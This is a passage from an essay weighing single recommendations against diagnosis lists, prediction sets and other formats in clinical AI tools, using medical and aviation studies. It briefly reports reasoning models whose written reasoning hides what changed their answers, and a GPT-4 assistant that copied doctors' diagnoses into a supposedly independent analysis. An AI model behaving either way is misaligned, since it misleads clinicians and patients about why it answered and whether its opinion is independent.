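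This literature is a poor basis for a rule about clinical software. Its participants were mostly consumers, and the studies usually measured whether they bought something and how satisfied they felt, not whether they were right. A list of five diagnoses is also shorter than the small display in the jam experiment. Redelmeier and Shafir's survey is closer to medicine and found an effect with only two options, so the case against lists should rest more on that study than on a general claim that people dislike choice.

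### Checking one argument or five

The recommendation should also come with its reasoning, so that the doctor can check each step. Suppose the tool gives four steps for the man with chest pain. First, sudden severe pain with a history of high blood pressure suggests a heart attack or a dissection. Second, the ECG changes fit a heart attack. Third, his blood pressure is the same in both arms, which makes a dissection less likely. Fourth, the most likely diagnosis is therefore a heart attack. The doctor knows that the third step is false, because the nurse found a large difference between the arms. She can see where the tool went wrong and that correcting the error makes a dissection more likely.

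Now suppose the tool lists five diagnoses, each with a short justification. Heart attack comes first because of the ECG and the man's age. Dissection comes second because of the sudden pain and the high blood pressure. These facts are all true, but the ranking is wrong, and the tool doesn't explain the ranking. It gives reasons for each diagnosis separately, while an argument for one diagnosis has to explain why it beats the others. Five justifications also take the doctor longer to read than one.

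Spitzer and colleagues explain the results of their radiology trial the same way, arguing that visible reasoning helps physicians identify and correct a model's errors.

A single recommendation loses its advantage if the reasoning leaves out the rival diagnosis. A tool that omits dissection can produce four true sentences that lead to "heart attack", and the doctor will find no false step because the mistake is an omission. The reasoning is worth checking only if it includes the main alternatives and the reasons for rejecting them. It then contains much of what a list contains, and the two formats differ mainly in whether the tool recommends one answer. A list whose justifications compared the items with each other would also make the formats more alike.

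A deeper problem is that the reasoning on the screen may not be how the model reached its answer. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), researchers at Anthropic added hints to test questions. When a hint changed a model's answer, the model's written reasoning usually did not mention the hint. A doctor can still use such reasoning to check whether the evidence supports the conclusion, but she cannot count on it to show why the model made a mistake.

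### When an explanation persuades and is wrong

Defenders of lists reply that a fluent explanation can persuade a doctor of a wrong answer as easily as a right one. Xu, Hu and colleagues tested this in two experiments using photographs of skin conditions, reported in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (2025). The paper is the preprint of a study that *Nature Medicine* published on 4 August 2026, according to Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*. The published study's main figures, as reported in Digital Health Insights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026), match the preprint's.

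In the first experiment, 623 people without medical training each classified 12 images as showing either a melanoma (a dangerous skin cancer) or a harmless mole. The AI was right about 10 of the 12. Everyone saw its answer and confidence. Some groups also saw a heat map of the areas that had influenced the answer, a set of similar images, or a written explanation by GPT-4V, an early OpenAI model that could interpret images. Overall accuracy rose from 69.7% without the AI to 75.8% with it. The table shows how accuracy changed in each group, in percentage points.

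| What people saw besides the answer | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence only | +8.6 | −14.6 |
| Heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 |
| Similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 |
| Written explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 |

The written explanation helped most when the AI was right and did the most harm when it was wrong. In one case the AI mistook an unusual but harmless mole for a melanoma, and the explanation was that the mole's two halves did not match, which sounded like a textbook warning sign. Lay people also gave the written explanations more credit than the heat maps or similar images when dermatologists had rated the explanations as poor.

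On average, the written explanations still did better than the bare answer because the AI was usually right. They added 4.8 points when it was right and subtracted 6.5 when it was wrong. If those effects stayed the same at other levels of accuracy, explanations would improve on the bare answer whenever the AI was right more than about 58% of the time. But a better average doesn't help the patient whose melanoma was missed, and it doesn't show which errors matter most.

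The second experiment was harder and is more relevant to clinical tools. It asked 153 primary care physicians to name up to three possible diagnoses for each of 12 images, out of dozens of skin conditions. The AI was right about 79% of the time. Its help raised the accuracy of the physicians' first diagnosis by about 21 percentage points, from 11.5%. The AI's answer alone produced the largest gain, 25.8 points, and the written explanation the smallest, 17.7 points, but the difference could easily be due to chance. The share of cases in which any of the three diagnoses was correct rose by 43.5 points, about twice as much as for the first diagnosis, which suggests that many physicians added the AI's answer to their list without putting it at the top.

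Xu and colleagues report that wrong advice hardly affected the physicians' accuracy, with or without an explanation, and conclude that expertise protected them. In *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, Zewe quotes Xu as saying that a clinician "already has a diagnosis in mind" and checks the AI against it. This is plausible, but the experiment is a weak test of it because the physicians were wrong nearly nine times out of ten and had little accuracy to lose. A physician who replaced her own wrong diagnosis with the AI's wrong diagnosis would have followed bad advice without changing her score.

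The researchers tried to address the difference between the two tasks by giving the physicians' task to 320 medical students, who turned out to be more deferential. But participants counted as deferential if they were right only when the AI was right. This includes anyone who independently judged the cases the AI got wrong and also got them wrong, so the measure partly reflects skill. The same problem affects the finding that deferential participants did worse without the AI.

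Two other results are relevant to how a tool should present a single recommendation. The written explanations made physicians' confidence match their accuracy more closely, even when the AI was wrong, so they may have helped physicians know when to be cautious. When physicians saw the AI's answer and written explanation before making their own diagnosis, the share classed as deferential was 19 percentage points higher than when they diagnosed the case first. The order made no significant difference to their final accuracy.

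Neither experiment settles whether one answer is better than a list, because every group saw only one answer. They also did not test whether visible reasoning exposes a faulty step. GPT-4V wrote its explanations after a separate image classifier had given its answer, so clinicians who use such explanations are reading something closer to a justification of the answer than a record of how the tool reached it.

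Better explanations might do more for specialists. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, a 2025 study of 76 dermatologists, average accuracy was 79.9% with the AI's predictions alone and 82.7% with explanations added. The gain was statistically significant but uneven. With the explanations, 34 dermatologists did better, 20 did worse and 22 did the same. For now, the *Nature Medicine* researchers doubt that longer explanations are the answer. Zewe reports that they suggest having users give their own diagnosis first and the AI then point out other conditions to consider, which would bring back some of the list.

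## The case for other ways of presenting advice

The right number of answers depends on the patient, so some researchers think a tool should not always show the same number, whether one or five. They would vary the number with the case, or instead change whether the tool gives a verdict at all, whether the doctor makes her own diagnosis first, or whether the tool withholds advice that is likely to be wrong.

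### How a prediction set works

A prediction set is a list of possible answers that a developer builds to contain the right one at a chosen rate, such as 90% of the time. The length of the list varies by case. Developers usually build these sets with conformal prediction. *A Tutorial on Conformal Prediction* (Shafer and Vovk, 2007) explains that they can add it to any prediction method. The software only has to give each possible answer a number, such as a probability, and the numbers need not be accurate.

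The developer starts with past cases, say 99, that the software was not trained on and for which doctors have established the right answer. Each case's score is one minus the probability that the software gave to the right answer. If a patient had a dissection and the software gave dissection a probability of 0.25, the case scores 0.75. The developer sorts the scores from lowest to highest and, for a target of 90%, takes the 90th as the cut-off.

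Suppose the cut-off is 0.85. For each new patient, the tool scores every possible diagnosis in the same way and lists those that score 0.85 or less, meaning those with a probability of at least 0.15.

| Patient | Highest probabilities | Scores | Answers on the list |
|---|---|---|---|
| A clear case | 0.90, 0.05 | 0.10, 0.95 | One |
| A puzzling case | 0.40, 0.30, 0.20, 0.10 | 0.60, 0.70, 0.80, 0.90 | Three |
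| The man with chest pain | 0.55, 0.25, 0.10, 0.06, 0.04 | 0.45, 0.75, 0.90, 0.94, 0.96 | Two |

The man's list contains heart attack and dissection, which are the two diagnoses his doctor most needs to tell apart.

The developer chooses the 90th score using a formula. With n past cases and an accepted error rate of α, the cut-off is the score in position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, which here is 100 × 0.9 = 90. The extra 1 stands for the new patient. If he is the same kind of case as the other 99, the score of his right answer is equally likely to take any of the 100 places when all the scores are ranked together, so it has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90. If it is, at most 89 of the past scores are below it, so it can't be higher than the cut-off, and the right answer is on the list.

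This argument assumes only that the past cases and the new one are exchangeable, meaning that shuffling their order would not change the probabilities. It works even for bad software, although bad software needs longer lists to reach 90%. To guarantee 95%, the developer also needs at least 19 past cases. With fewer, the tool has to list every possible answer.

Supporters like prediction sets because the length of the list shows the doctor how uncertain the software's prediction is. *Toward uncertainty-aware clinical decision support for treatment response prediction in metastatic NSCLC*, a 2026 lung cancer study, explains that a set with more than one answer means the measurements so far have not settled the question, so the patient needs closer monitoring or more tests. According to the study, such a set does not mean that the treatment will fail.

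*Probing, Fusion, and Trustworthiness* (2026) gives a real example with a cut-off of 0.860, almost the same as the invented one. The software was classifying a patient's breast cancer, and the set had three labels that disagreed about HER2, a protein that certain cancer drugs target. The doctor would need further laboratory tests before choosing a treatment. Across four cancer classification tasks, the sets contained the right label in 79.7% of the cases in which the software's first answer was wrong. This figure is encouraging, but developers can raise it by making the lists longer, as they can with top-k accuracy. No clinicians used the sets, so the figure shows only how often a clinician would have had the chance to correct an error.

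### A guarantee for patients on average

The 90% applies to patients on average, not to each patient. Suppose 900 of 1,000 patients with chest pain have a heart attack and 100 have a dissection. If the lists contain the right answer for 855 of the first group and 45 of the second, they meet the 90% rate overall. But they leave out dissection for 55 of the 100 patients who have one.

The first of several objections in *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (Hullman, Wu and colleagues, 2025) is that developers cannot promise each individual patient a 90% chance that the list contains the right answer without making assumptions about how the data are distributed. Developers can get closer by making a separate promise for each group of patients, but they then need enough past cases in every group, which is hard for a rare disease. Hullman and colleagues found that even researchers sometimes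 describe prediction sets as "personalized". A busy doctor who reads "90%" at the top of a list is likely to make the same mistake.

A particular tool's true rate can also differ from the average, because it depends on which past cases the developer happened to use. According to a formula in *Improving Expert Predictions with Conformal Prediction* (Straitouri, Wang and colleagues, 2022), a tool calibrated on 99 cases could easily have a true rate of 87% or 93%. More cases would narrow that range, but they would not help if the hospital bought a new scanner or began to treat a different kind of patient, since the new cases would no longer be exchangeable with the old ones.

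Clinicians may want to use the sets for something the guarantee does not cover. In interviews by Lu and colleagues, which Hullman and colleagues describe, clinicians said they would use a set to rule out conditions that make a treatment dangerous. The doctor with the chest-pain patient would want to do this before giving a blood thinner. With a cut-off of 0.85, however, the tool omits any diagnosis with a probability below 0.15. If it gave heart attack a probability of 0.80 and dissection 0.14, the doctor would see only "heart attack". Few doctors would call a 14% chance of a torn aorta "highly improbable", to use the FDA's phrase.

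A developer could set a stricter target for the most dangerous errors. *Certify, Report, or Refuse* (2026) tries this in three medical imaging settings. It builds the sets of answers around errors that would lead to a seriously wrong action, and tests whether there is enough evidence to promise a limit on those errors. The evidence supported an overall limit of 5% for a COVID-19 dataset and a skin-lesion dataset, but not a limit of 1% in any setting. There were too few severe cases to support 1%, even if there had been no errors. As a rough guide, a developer needs about 300 relevant cases without an error to be 95% sure that the error rate is below 1%.

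A stricter target also makes the lists longer, and they may already contain answers that no expert would consider. *Validation of conformal prediction in cervical atypia classification* (2026) compared prediction sets for images of cervical cells with several experts' labels for the same images. Three conformal methods, each applied to three models, reliably included the true label but often added unlikely ones.

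Hullman and colleagues also object that a prediction set doesn't show which item is more credible. With the same cut-off, probabilities of 0.80 and 0.16 produce the same two-item list as 0.43 and 0.42, although a doctor might act differently in the two cases. Showing the probabilities would help if they were accurate. Developers often use prediction sets because the probabilities are inaccurate, and making them accurate takes a great deal of data when there are many possible answers. If a tool's probabilities are accurate, the doctor is probably better off seeing them, because she can weigh them against the harm each mistake would do.

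### Experiments with prediction sets

Straitouri and colleagues proposed the most restrictive use of a prediction set, in which the expert must choose an answer from the set. This frees the expert from judging when to trust the software, which people often do badly. It also lets the developer look for the error rate at which the expert does best, since a short list often omits the right answer and a long one includes more answers to confuse. The researchers estimated that experts would make about 80% fewer mistakes with the system than alone, but they simulated the experts' choices using a statistical model of which answers people tend to mix up.

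Straitouri and Rodriguez later tested the restriction with people. Zhang, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues (2024) report in *Evaluating the Utility of Conformal Prediction Sets for AI-Advised Image Labeling* that it seemed to make people more accurate than a free choice among 16 labels when the software was well calibrated. Few hospitals could accept such a rule, because a doctor who has found unequal blood pressures must be able to diagnose a dissection that the software left out. Straitouri and colleagues say that experts should be able to switch the system off in extreme circumstances, but then the expert must again judge when to trust it.

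*Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* (Cresswell, Sui and colleagues, 2024) reports a randomized trial that is more useful for comparing lists, because it separates the effect of varying a list's length from that of offering several answers. Each of 450 members of the public did one of three tasks: naming an object in a photograph shown for about a fifth of a second, naming the emotion in a Reddit comment, or classifying a name in a sentence from Wikipedia. In each task, one group had no help, a second always saw three suggestions, and a third saw a prediction set, whose length varied. The researchers matched the two kinds of list so that they contained the right answer about equally often. The prediction sets had between 1.7 and 2.5 items on average.

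People with prediction sets were more accurate than people with three suggestions in every task. In the emotion task, for example, they were right 59.1% of the time, compared with 55.4%. But prediction sets clearly saved time only in the Wikipedia task, and in the emotion task people without any help were the fastest.

These results are good evidence against fixing lists at three answers. They do not show that prediction sets are better than single recommendations, because no group always saw a single answer. The sets helped most when they contained only one item, so part of their advantage may have come from acting as single recommendations in easy cases. People added little to the software's accuracy in two of the three tasks. The software's first answer was right for 67.2% of the emotions, so people would have done better by always accepting it than they did by choosing from the sets.

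Zhang and colleagues did include a group that saw one answer. They recruited 600 people online, and each labelled 16 photographs, choosing from a very large number of labels. One group had no help. The others saw the software's first answer with its probability, its top ten answers with probabilities, or a prediction set. On ordinary photographs, people who saw prediction sets were no more accurate than those who saw the other suggestions, and were sometimes less accurate. On photographs that the researchers had spoiled with heavy blur, snow or frost, the sets gave some advantage, particularly when they were small.

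This result is promising for medicine, where software is often given images unlike those it was trained on, but the mathematical guarantee no longer applies to such images. The sets in this experiment still contained the right answer at a good rate because they became much longer for difficult images. Very long sets occurred even with ordinary photographs. Of the 25,000 that the researchers used to check the method, more than half produced a set with at most one label, but 1,179 produced a set with over 100. A doctor could use a list that long only as a sign that the software could not help.

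The tasks in these experiments needed no special training. A radiologist might get less from a prediction set because she already knows the main alternatives, or more because she can tell quickly which one fits.

### Evidence without a verdict

All the designs so far give the doctor answers. In 2023 the computer scientist Tim Miller proposed a tool that would help her judge her own, and called it "evaluative AI". As Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026), in *Show me the evidence*, summarise the idea, the tool gives evidence for and against each possible outcome and does not recommend any of them. Part of such a screen for the man with chest pain might look like this:

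| Diagnosis | Evidence for | Evidence against |
|---|---|---|
| Heart attack | Severe chest pain; age 58; years of high blood pressure; ECG changes | Much lower blood pressure in the left arm |
| Aortic dissection | Sudden severe pain that he also feels in his back; years of high blood pressure; much lower blood pressure in the left arm | ECG changes that fit a heart attack, although a dissection can cause these too |

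The main difference from an ordinary list with justifications is the right-hand column, which shows the doctor that one finding counts against the first diagnosis and for the second. She could easily miss this if the list gave only the reasons in favour of each diagnosis.

*Beyond Recommendations* (Zhang, Feger and colleagues, 2024) explains the thinking behind this and similar proposals. People who start from a recommendation reason backward, looking for facts that would justify it, whereas people who start from the facts reason forward and can use what they know about the situation. Miller argues that recommendations take control away from people and don't fit the way they make decisions.

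Some medical software already works a little like this. *Beyond Recommendations* describes a tool that shows pathologists the parts of an image that might contain a tumour, without giving its own classification or confidence. Its designers set it to include almost anything suspicious, so a pathologist who finds no cancer in those parts can be fairly sure there is none elsewhere. A proposed redesign of a tool for sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, would give a risk score and also suggest laboratory tests to reduce the uncertainty about what will happen to the patient.

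To test the broader idea, the researchers asked 32 professional pilots to decide where to land when they could not reach their destination. One version of the software recommended up to three airports after the emergency began. Another highlighted possible problems at nearby airports, such as a wet runway, throughout the flight but gave no recommendations. A third version did both, and a basic version had no AI.

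With the continuous highlights, pilots thought more about matters the software did not cover, and they accepted this version better than the recommendations. The highlights led to faster decisions when the software also gave recommendations, which counts against leaving recommendations out altogether. A recommendation may help someone who already understands the situation, and do harm mainly when it comes first. The pilots had time to build that understanding during normal flight, whereas an emergency doctor usually meets the patient after the emergency has begun. A hospital ward, where staff watch the same patients for days, would be a closer match to the cockpit.

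Warren and colleagues studied how people use evidence alongside an AI verdict. In their experiment, 208 people recruited online looked at claims that an AI system had classified as true or false. They could open the two documents behind each verdict and had to decide whether to use the verdict or do more research. They rated the evidence as the most useful information, regardless of whether the AI was right, how certain it was, or whether it gave an explanation. They used the evidence less when they also had a written explanation, but returned to it when the explanation seemed weak.

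A doctor might therefore read the evidence if it is on the same screen, but people are less willing to go and find it. Warren and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which people opened the sources behind an AI's answer only 22% to 28% of the time. In their own pilot sessions, however, participants with unlimited time often read the documents and ignored the AI. The researchers then set a limit of five minutes per claim and changed the question to make people consider the verdict. People may be more likely to use evidence well when they have time for it. But every participant saw a verdict, so the experiment did not test Miller's design.

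The main objection to that design is that it hides the software's best guess. If the software is usually right, a doctor who does not see that guess may do worse than one who simply accepts it. She also has to weigh all the evidence herself, which is more work than choosing from a ranked list. The software still influences her through the evidence it selects. If nobody had entered the man's blood pressures, the column of evidence against a heart attack would be empty, and a heart attack would look more likely than it is.

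### The clinician gives the first opinion

A simpler way to protect a doctor's judgement is to ask for it before showing her the software's answer. The answer then cannot pull her initial estimate towards it, an effect known as anchoring. The dermatology experiment by Xu and colleagues gave this idea only mixed support.

Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026), in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, tested the effect of when doctors see an AI's analysis, using a version of GPT-4 that they had instructed to work with doctors. Seventy US physicians, nearly all in internal medicine, had an hour to work through up to six written cases based on real patients. One group saw the AI's analysis before giving any answers. The other group answered first, using ordinary resources such as Google, then pasted the case and their answers into the AI and could revise their answers. In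 both groups, the AI gave a ranked list of five diagnoses and seven suggested next steps. It could also compare its analysis with the doctor's, point out disagreements and criticise each diagnosis.

Graders scored the answers on a 19-point scale, giving credit for plausible diagnoses, evidence for and against them, the final diagnosis and the next steps.

| Condition | Average score |
|---|---|
| Doctors before seeing the AI's analysis | 75% |
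| Doctors who answered first and then saw the AI's analysis | 82% |
| Doctors who saw the AI's analysis first | 85% |
| AI alone | 87% |

The overall difference between the two orders could have been chance, and the trial was only large enough to detect a difference of about 10 percentage points. On the final diagnosis and next steps, which matter most to a patient, the doctors who saw the AI first scored 8.9% higher, a statistically significant difference. They also took about a minute less per case, but this could have been chance.

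This complicates the case for having the clinician answer first. The AI scored higher than the doctors, and letting it influence them early seems to have done no harm on average. But the averages include cases in which the AI was right, and the argument for going first is about cases in which it was wrong. The trial does show that late advice can do harm. Among the doctors who answered first, scores for the final diagnosis and next steps fell in 12 cases after they saw the AI's analysis, though they rose in 52.

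The size of the improvement is also less certain than it appears in the table. The same doctors scored 75% on their first answers and 82% later, and no separate group worked without AI, so some of the improvement could come from a second look at the case. The cases were also written summaries, so the doctors did not have to question or examine a patient.

Everett and colleagues found a different problem with asking the doctor first: the AI copied her. They looked at 29 cases from each group and checked whether all three of the doctor's initial diagnoses appeared in the AI's supposedly independent analysis. This happened in 3% of cases when the AI went first, but in 48% when it had already received the doctor's answers, even though it had been instructed to disregard them. A doctor who wrongly diagnosed a heart attack could therefore get what looked like a second opinion agreeing with her.

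Developers could avoid this by running the analysis before the software receives the doctor's answers, and keeping the result hidden until she has finished. The drawback for the doctor would be harder to avoid. Zhang, Feger and colleagues note that such designs reduce over-reliance but that people dislike using them, partly because they get no help while forming their first opinion. A doctor who has no idea what is wrong with the patient may need help most at that stage.

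### Withholding doubtful advice

If wrong advice makes clinicians less accurate, a tool could hide its lowest-confidence advice. Researchers often assume that a clinician will then decide as she would have without any AI. *On the Limits of Selective AI Prediction* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025) tested this assumption with 259 clinicians, including physicians, physician assistants and nurse practitioners.

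The patients had acute respiratory failure, in which the lungs cannot keep up with the body's needs. The clinicians had to decide which, if any, of three diseases were contributing to it. These were pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD, a long-term lung disease). Each clinician assessed three patients without AI and then six with it. The AI gave each disease a score from 0 to 100. For half of the six patients, at least one of its scores was usually wrong. Some clinicians saw every score, while others saw the message "the model defers to you" in place of the unreliable ones.

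The table shows how the clinicians did on the diseases for which the AI was unreliable.

| Measure | No AI | Wrong score shown | Score withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct diagnoses | 66% | 56% | 64% |
| Correct treatment decisions | 64% | 53% | 58% |
| Disease diagnosed when absent | 27% | 43% | 21% |
| Disease missed when present | 39% | 44% | 46% |

Wrong scores reduced diagnostic accuracy by 10 percentage points, and withholding them recovered most of that loss. But when the AI withheld a score, clinicians made fewer false-positive diagnoses and missed more diseases. The increase in missed diagnoses, from 39% to 46%, was not statistically significant, but the 35% increase in missed treatments, relative to having no AI, was. The assumption that withholding advice has no effect of its own therefore looks wrong, at least for treatment.

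Some clinicians may have taken the message to mean that the disease was absent, although the researchers had tried to prevent this by requiring everyone in that group to correctly answer a question about its meaning before continuing. The remaining scores may also have drawn attention to the other diseases. If a tool showed the chest-pain doctor scores for heart attack and pulmonary embolism but withheld the one for dissection, she might spend her time on the first two. Clinicians also rated patients as more difficult when the AI deferred, so the message may have changed how they approached the case.

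Whether this trade-off is worthwhile depends on the disease and the treatment. Fewer false diagnoses mean fewer patients taking drugs they don't need, but a missed case of pneumonia can leave someone without antibiotics. A tool might work better if it explained why it had withheld a score and suggested a test, though Jabbour and colleagues did not try this.

Their design also made abstention look easier than it is. The researchers knew the right answers and chose by hand which scores to hide. They hid 28 of 135, and the AI was right on only about 10% of those. They deliberately included a few mistakes, but a real tool would have to detect its own errors, and some errors come with high confidence. If the software gave heart attack a score of 95% for a man with a dissection, a rule that hid uncertain answers would still show that score, and a prediction set with a cut-off of 0.85 would contain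 only heart attack.

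## Experiments on lists and recommendations in cockpits and control rooms

Researchers in human factors, the study of how people work with machines, tested computer advice on pilots and control-room operators decades before language models could suggest a diagnosis. Few of their experiments compared a list with a single recommendation. Most compared one suggestion with none, or a description of the problem with an instruction about what to do. The experiments therefore provide more evidence about how wrong advice misleads skilled people than about whether a longer list would protect them.

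### A poor route to San Antonio

Layton, Smith and McCoy (1994), in *Design of a Cooperative Problem-Solving System for En-Route Flight Planning*, asked 30 airline pilots to change the routes of four flights that had run into bad weather. The pilots came from eight major airlines and had flown commercially for an average of 9,300 hours. Each pilot used one of three versions of a planning program, with ten pilots per version.

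In all three versions, the pilot could draw a new route on a map, point by point, and the computer worked out the fuel and the arrival time. In the second, the pilot could also set limits on turbulence and rain and ask for the shortest route within them. In the third, the computer also suggested a route without being asked.

The third flight tested what happens when the computer is wrong. The plane was going from Cheyenne to San Antonio, with thunderstorms scattered along the way. The computer treated the weather forecast as certain, so it suggested an eastern route between two severe storms that might grow and merge. A western route was the better choice.

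| Version | Pilots who worked out routes both east and west | Pilots who chose the poor eastern route |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot draws the route | 5 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Pilot can ask for a route | 3 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| Computer suggests a route unasked | 9 of 10 | 4 of 10 |

The pilots who got an automatic suggestion took the poor route most often, but a difference between one in ten and four in ten could easily be due to chance, and Layton and colleagues report no statistical test of it. More surprisingly, nine of the ten pilots with an automatic suggestion worked out an alternative in detail, so most of those who took the poor route had not accepted it blindly. Several of them drew the western route and rejected it only because the forecast showed moderate turbulence near the end. They then returned to the computer's route without considering how the storms on either side of it might develop.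 One of them said afterwards that he would have preferred the western route.

A doctor with a ranked list could make the same mistake. She might reject dissection because the ECG changes fit a heart attack, then return to heart attack without asking what evidence counts against it. Listing a second diagnosis helps only if she tests the first just as hard.

The first flight may help explain what makes people test a suggestion. A line of thunderstorms blocked the way from Portland to the Chicago area, and all 30 pilots went north of it. Of the 20 who could get a route from the computer, 18 took the one it suggested, which passed fairly close to the storm. Only two of the ten who drew their own routes chose that path, and six stayed farther away. Drawing made these pilots zoom in on the point where they had to decide whether to turn, where they could see how close the storm was. Some then wondered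 aloud whether the storm might move. Both paths were reasonable, so nobody made an error, but the pilots who drew their routes gave more thought to whether the forecast could be wrong.

Drawing routes themselves also led pilots to make other mistakes. On the second flight, four of the ten who drew their own routes went south into headwinds, which used about 3% more fuel and added eight minutes. Three pilots in that group never opened the wind map. On the flight to San Antonio, one pilot's route went all the way round the storms and used 24% more fuel than the sensible western route.

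None of the three versions in the experiment offered a list, but Layton and colleagues propose one as a remedy. The computer could show the best route for each way round a storm, so the pilot would have to look at the weather to choose between them. They call this speculation and warn that pilots might fixate on the computer's routes and miss a better one, or fail to notice that one of them is bad. One of the intensive-care doctors in Bristol had the same worry about a list of three options.

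The fourth flight gave a stronger case for leaving the choice to the pilot. There was an isolated storm near Dallas. Seventeen pilots passed north of it, ten went south and three kept to the original route. The northern path saved about three minutes, while the southern one kept clear of the storm, which was drifting north-east. Layton and colleagues saw no objective way to say who was right. A patient with kidney failure and her doctor face a similar choice between acceptable treatments.

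### Naming the problem or giving the order

Ice on an aircraft's wings and ice on its tail can both make a pilot lose control, but the right responses are almost opposite. A pilot who mistakes one for the other can make things worse, as a doctor can by giving a blood thinner to a patient with an aortic dissection.

In *Supporting decision making and action selection under time pressure and uncertainty*, Sarter and Schroeder (2001) had 27 pilots fly 20 simulated approaches in icing conditions. Nine pilots had no aid, nine had a status display that showed the kind of icing, and nine had a command display that also showed how to respond. The researchers varied whether the aid was accurate, how familiar the icing was, when it began and whether the autopilot was on.

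Accurate advice from either display helped pilots. When the advice was wrong, they did worse than pilots with no aid, especially with the command display. *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012) attributes this mainly to pilots following the display even though they could feel that the plane's behavior contradicted it.

The status display gave a single diagnosis, so the experiment did not compare a list with a recommendation. The clinical equivalent would be comparing "heart attack" with "heart attack: give the blood thinner". The results suggest that an aid does less harm if it gives a diagnosis without an order, perhaps because the pilot has another chance to notice a contradiction while deciding how to respond. They don't show that a second diagnosis would have helped. They also suggest a distinction between diagnoses and treatments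 that the FDA's guidance does not make, since a specific output of either kind fails criterion 3.

In the study by Zhang and colleagues, pilots had to choose an airport. Their comments suggested that designers should focus on helping pilots gather information quickly instead of giving them recommendations.

### A full list, a short list and one best choice

Rovira, McGarry and Parasuraman (2007) came closest to testing the difference between listing options and recommending one. Their participants made targeting decisions in a simulated military command centre. One aid only organised the information. Three others advised on the decision by giving a full list of options, a short list or one best choice, and this advice was sometimes wrong.

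Manzey and colleagues report that every kind of aid improved performance when it was accurate. When an aid was wrong, participants made less accurate decisions than they did without help, and accuracy fell most when the aid gave a single best choice. This fits the FDA's 2022 reason for preferring lists.

This result supports lists less strongly than it appears to. When the aid was usually right, its occasional errors reduced accuracy more with all three forms of advice than when the computer only organised the information and left participants to inspect it without suggesting options. A list therefore seems to have reduced the harm from these errors without removing it.

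The formats also differ in whether the right answer stays on the screen when the computer's advice is wrong. A full list of every possible option includes it, so a participant who distrusts the advice can still find it, but a wrong single choice leaves it out. The list a doctor sees is more like the short list, which can also omit the right answer, as some of GPT-4's lists did in the experiment by Spitzer and colleagues.

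Manzey and colleagues' own experiment makes the picture less tidy. They trained 56 engineering students to supervise the simulated life-support system of a remote space capsule, in which nine different faults could occur. Some students had no aid. The others had one of three:

| Aid | What the computer did | What it left to the student |
|---|---|---|
| Analysis | Named the fault | Working out what to do, and doing it |
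| Action selection | Named the fault and listed the steps to take | Carrying out the steps |
| Action implementation | Named the fault, listed the steps and carried them out | Confirming the plan |

The aids improved performance and reduced the students' workload, by amounts that depended on how automated the aid was. Automation bias was similar with all three, although the researchers had expected the more automated aids to cause more of it. This result conflicts with the icing experiment. One possible reason is that a student who had accepted a wrong diagnosis had few chances to notice the mistake before ordering the repair, while a pilot with a status display could feel the plane while deciding what to do.

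Manzey and colleagues report that in earlier experiments with the same simulator, 21% of participants in one study and 75% in another accepted a wrong diagnosis from the aid. Most who accepted it had not looked at the readings they needed to check it. Only a minority of the participants who looked at all the necessary readings accepted the wrong diagnosis. People who had never seen the aid fail were more likely to accept its diagnoses without checking them.

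If most commission errors come from a failure to check, a list will prevent them only to the extent that it makes people check. It might, because a doctor who sees a named alternative knows what to look for. But Manzey and colleagues' second experiment suggests that some people look at contradictory readings without taking them in, while others notice the contradiction and discount it. With "aortic dissection" on the screen, a doctor who would have glanced past the uneven blood pressures might realise what they mean. The list would help less if the doctor had noticed them and decided to trust the software instead.

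More automation does not always reduce checking. In a study by Lorenz and colleagues, described by Manzey and colleagues, participants spent more time checking the computer's diagnosis when it would start a repair unless they objected. The prospect of an automatic repair may have kept them alert, but the reason is uncertain because time pressure differed between the groups and practice also affected the results.

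### When people and computers both generate options

In a simulated control task, Endsley and Kaber (1999) varied whether the person, the computer or both generated the possible actions, and who then chose between them. People did worse when they and the computer generated options together than when either generated them alone, a result that is awkward for supporters of lists.

The usual explanation is that the list distracts the doctor and makes her doubt her own judgment. Suppose an emergency doctor has already thought of a heart attack, a dissection and a collapsed lung when the software shows five candidates, two of which match hers. She now has to consider three more and decide whether the software left out a collapsed lung because the findings make it unlikely or because nobody entered the breath sounds. She may also begin to doubt a diagnosis she had good reasons for. All this takes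 attention away from the patient, and she may end up with the diagnosis she would have reached anyway.

The finding applies to most clinical lists, because doctors can add their own diagnoses. It is weaker evidence against closed lists, where the user must pick one of the options given, as with the restricted prediction sets that Straitouri and Rodriguez tested. A single recommendation gives a doctor less to compare but does not avoid the problem, since she must still compare it with any diagnosis of her own.

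The weight this result deserves depends on what slowed people down. In a fast-moving control task, the situation gets worse while people compare options, whereas a doctor on a ward round often has a few minutes to do so. The task also could not show whether the extra thought would have helped with a harder problem. Manzey and colleagues cite the study among those in which a medium degree of automation helped people stay aware of the situation and keep their skills, so it does not support automating everything.

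### Where more automation begins to cost more

Onnasch and colleagues (2014) meta-analysed experiments of this kind. As the computer took over more of the task, performance improved when the automation worked but suffered more when it failed. These losses were most likely once the computer selected actions as well as analysing information.

This boundary between analysis and action selection depends on what the aid suggests, not on how many options it gives. In Manzey and colleagues' experiment, the aid that named one fault counted as analysis, and the one that added steps to take counted as action selection. By the same reasoning, "heart attack" and a list of five diagnoses are both analysis, while one treatment and a list of three treatments both help to select an action. The meta-analysis gives a reason to be more careful with software that recommends treatment than with software that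 suggests a diagnosis, but it provides little evidence on whether either kind should give one answer or several.

In an emergency, a single diagnosis can also work as an order to treat, even if the screen never mentions a drug. Once a doctor has accepted "heart attack", for example, the blood thinner follows almost automatically, whereas a diagnosis of mild arthritis leaves the doctor much more to decide.

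### Second opinions beside the AI's advice

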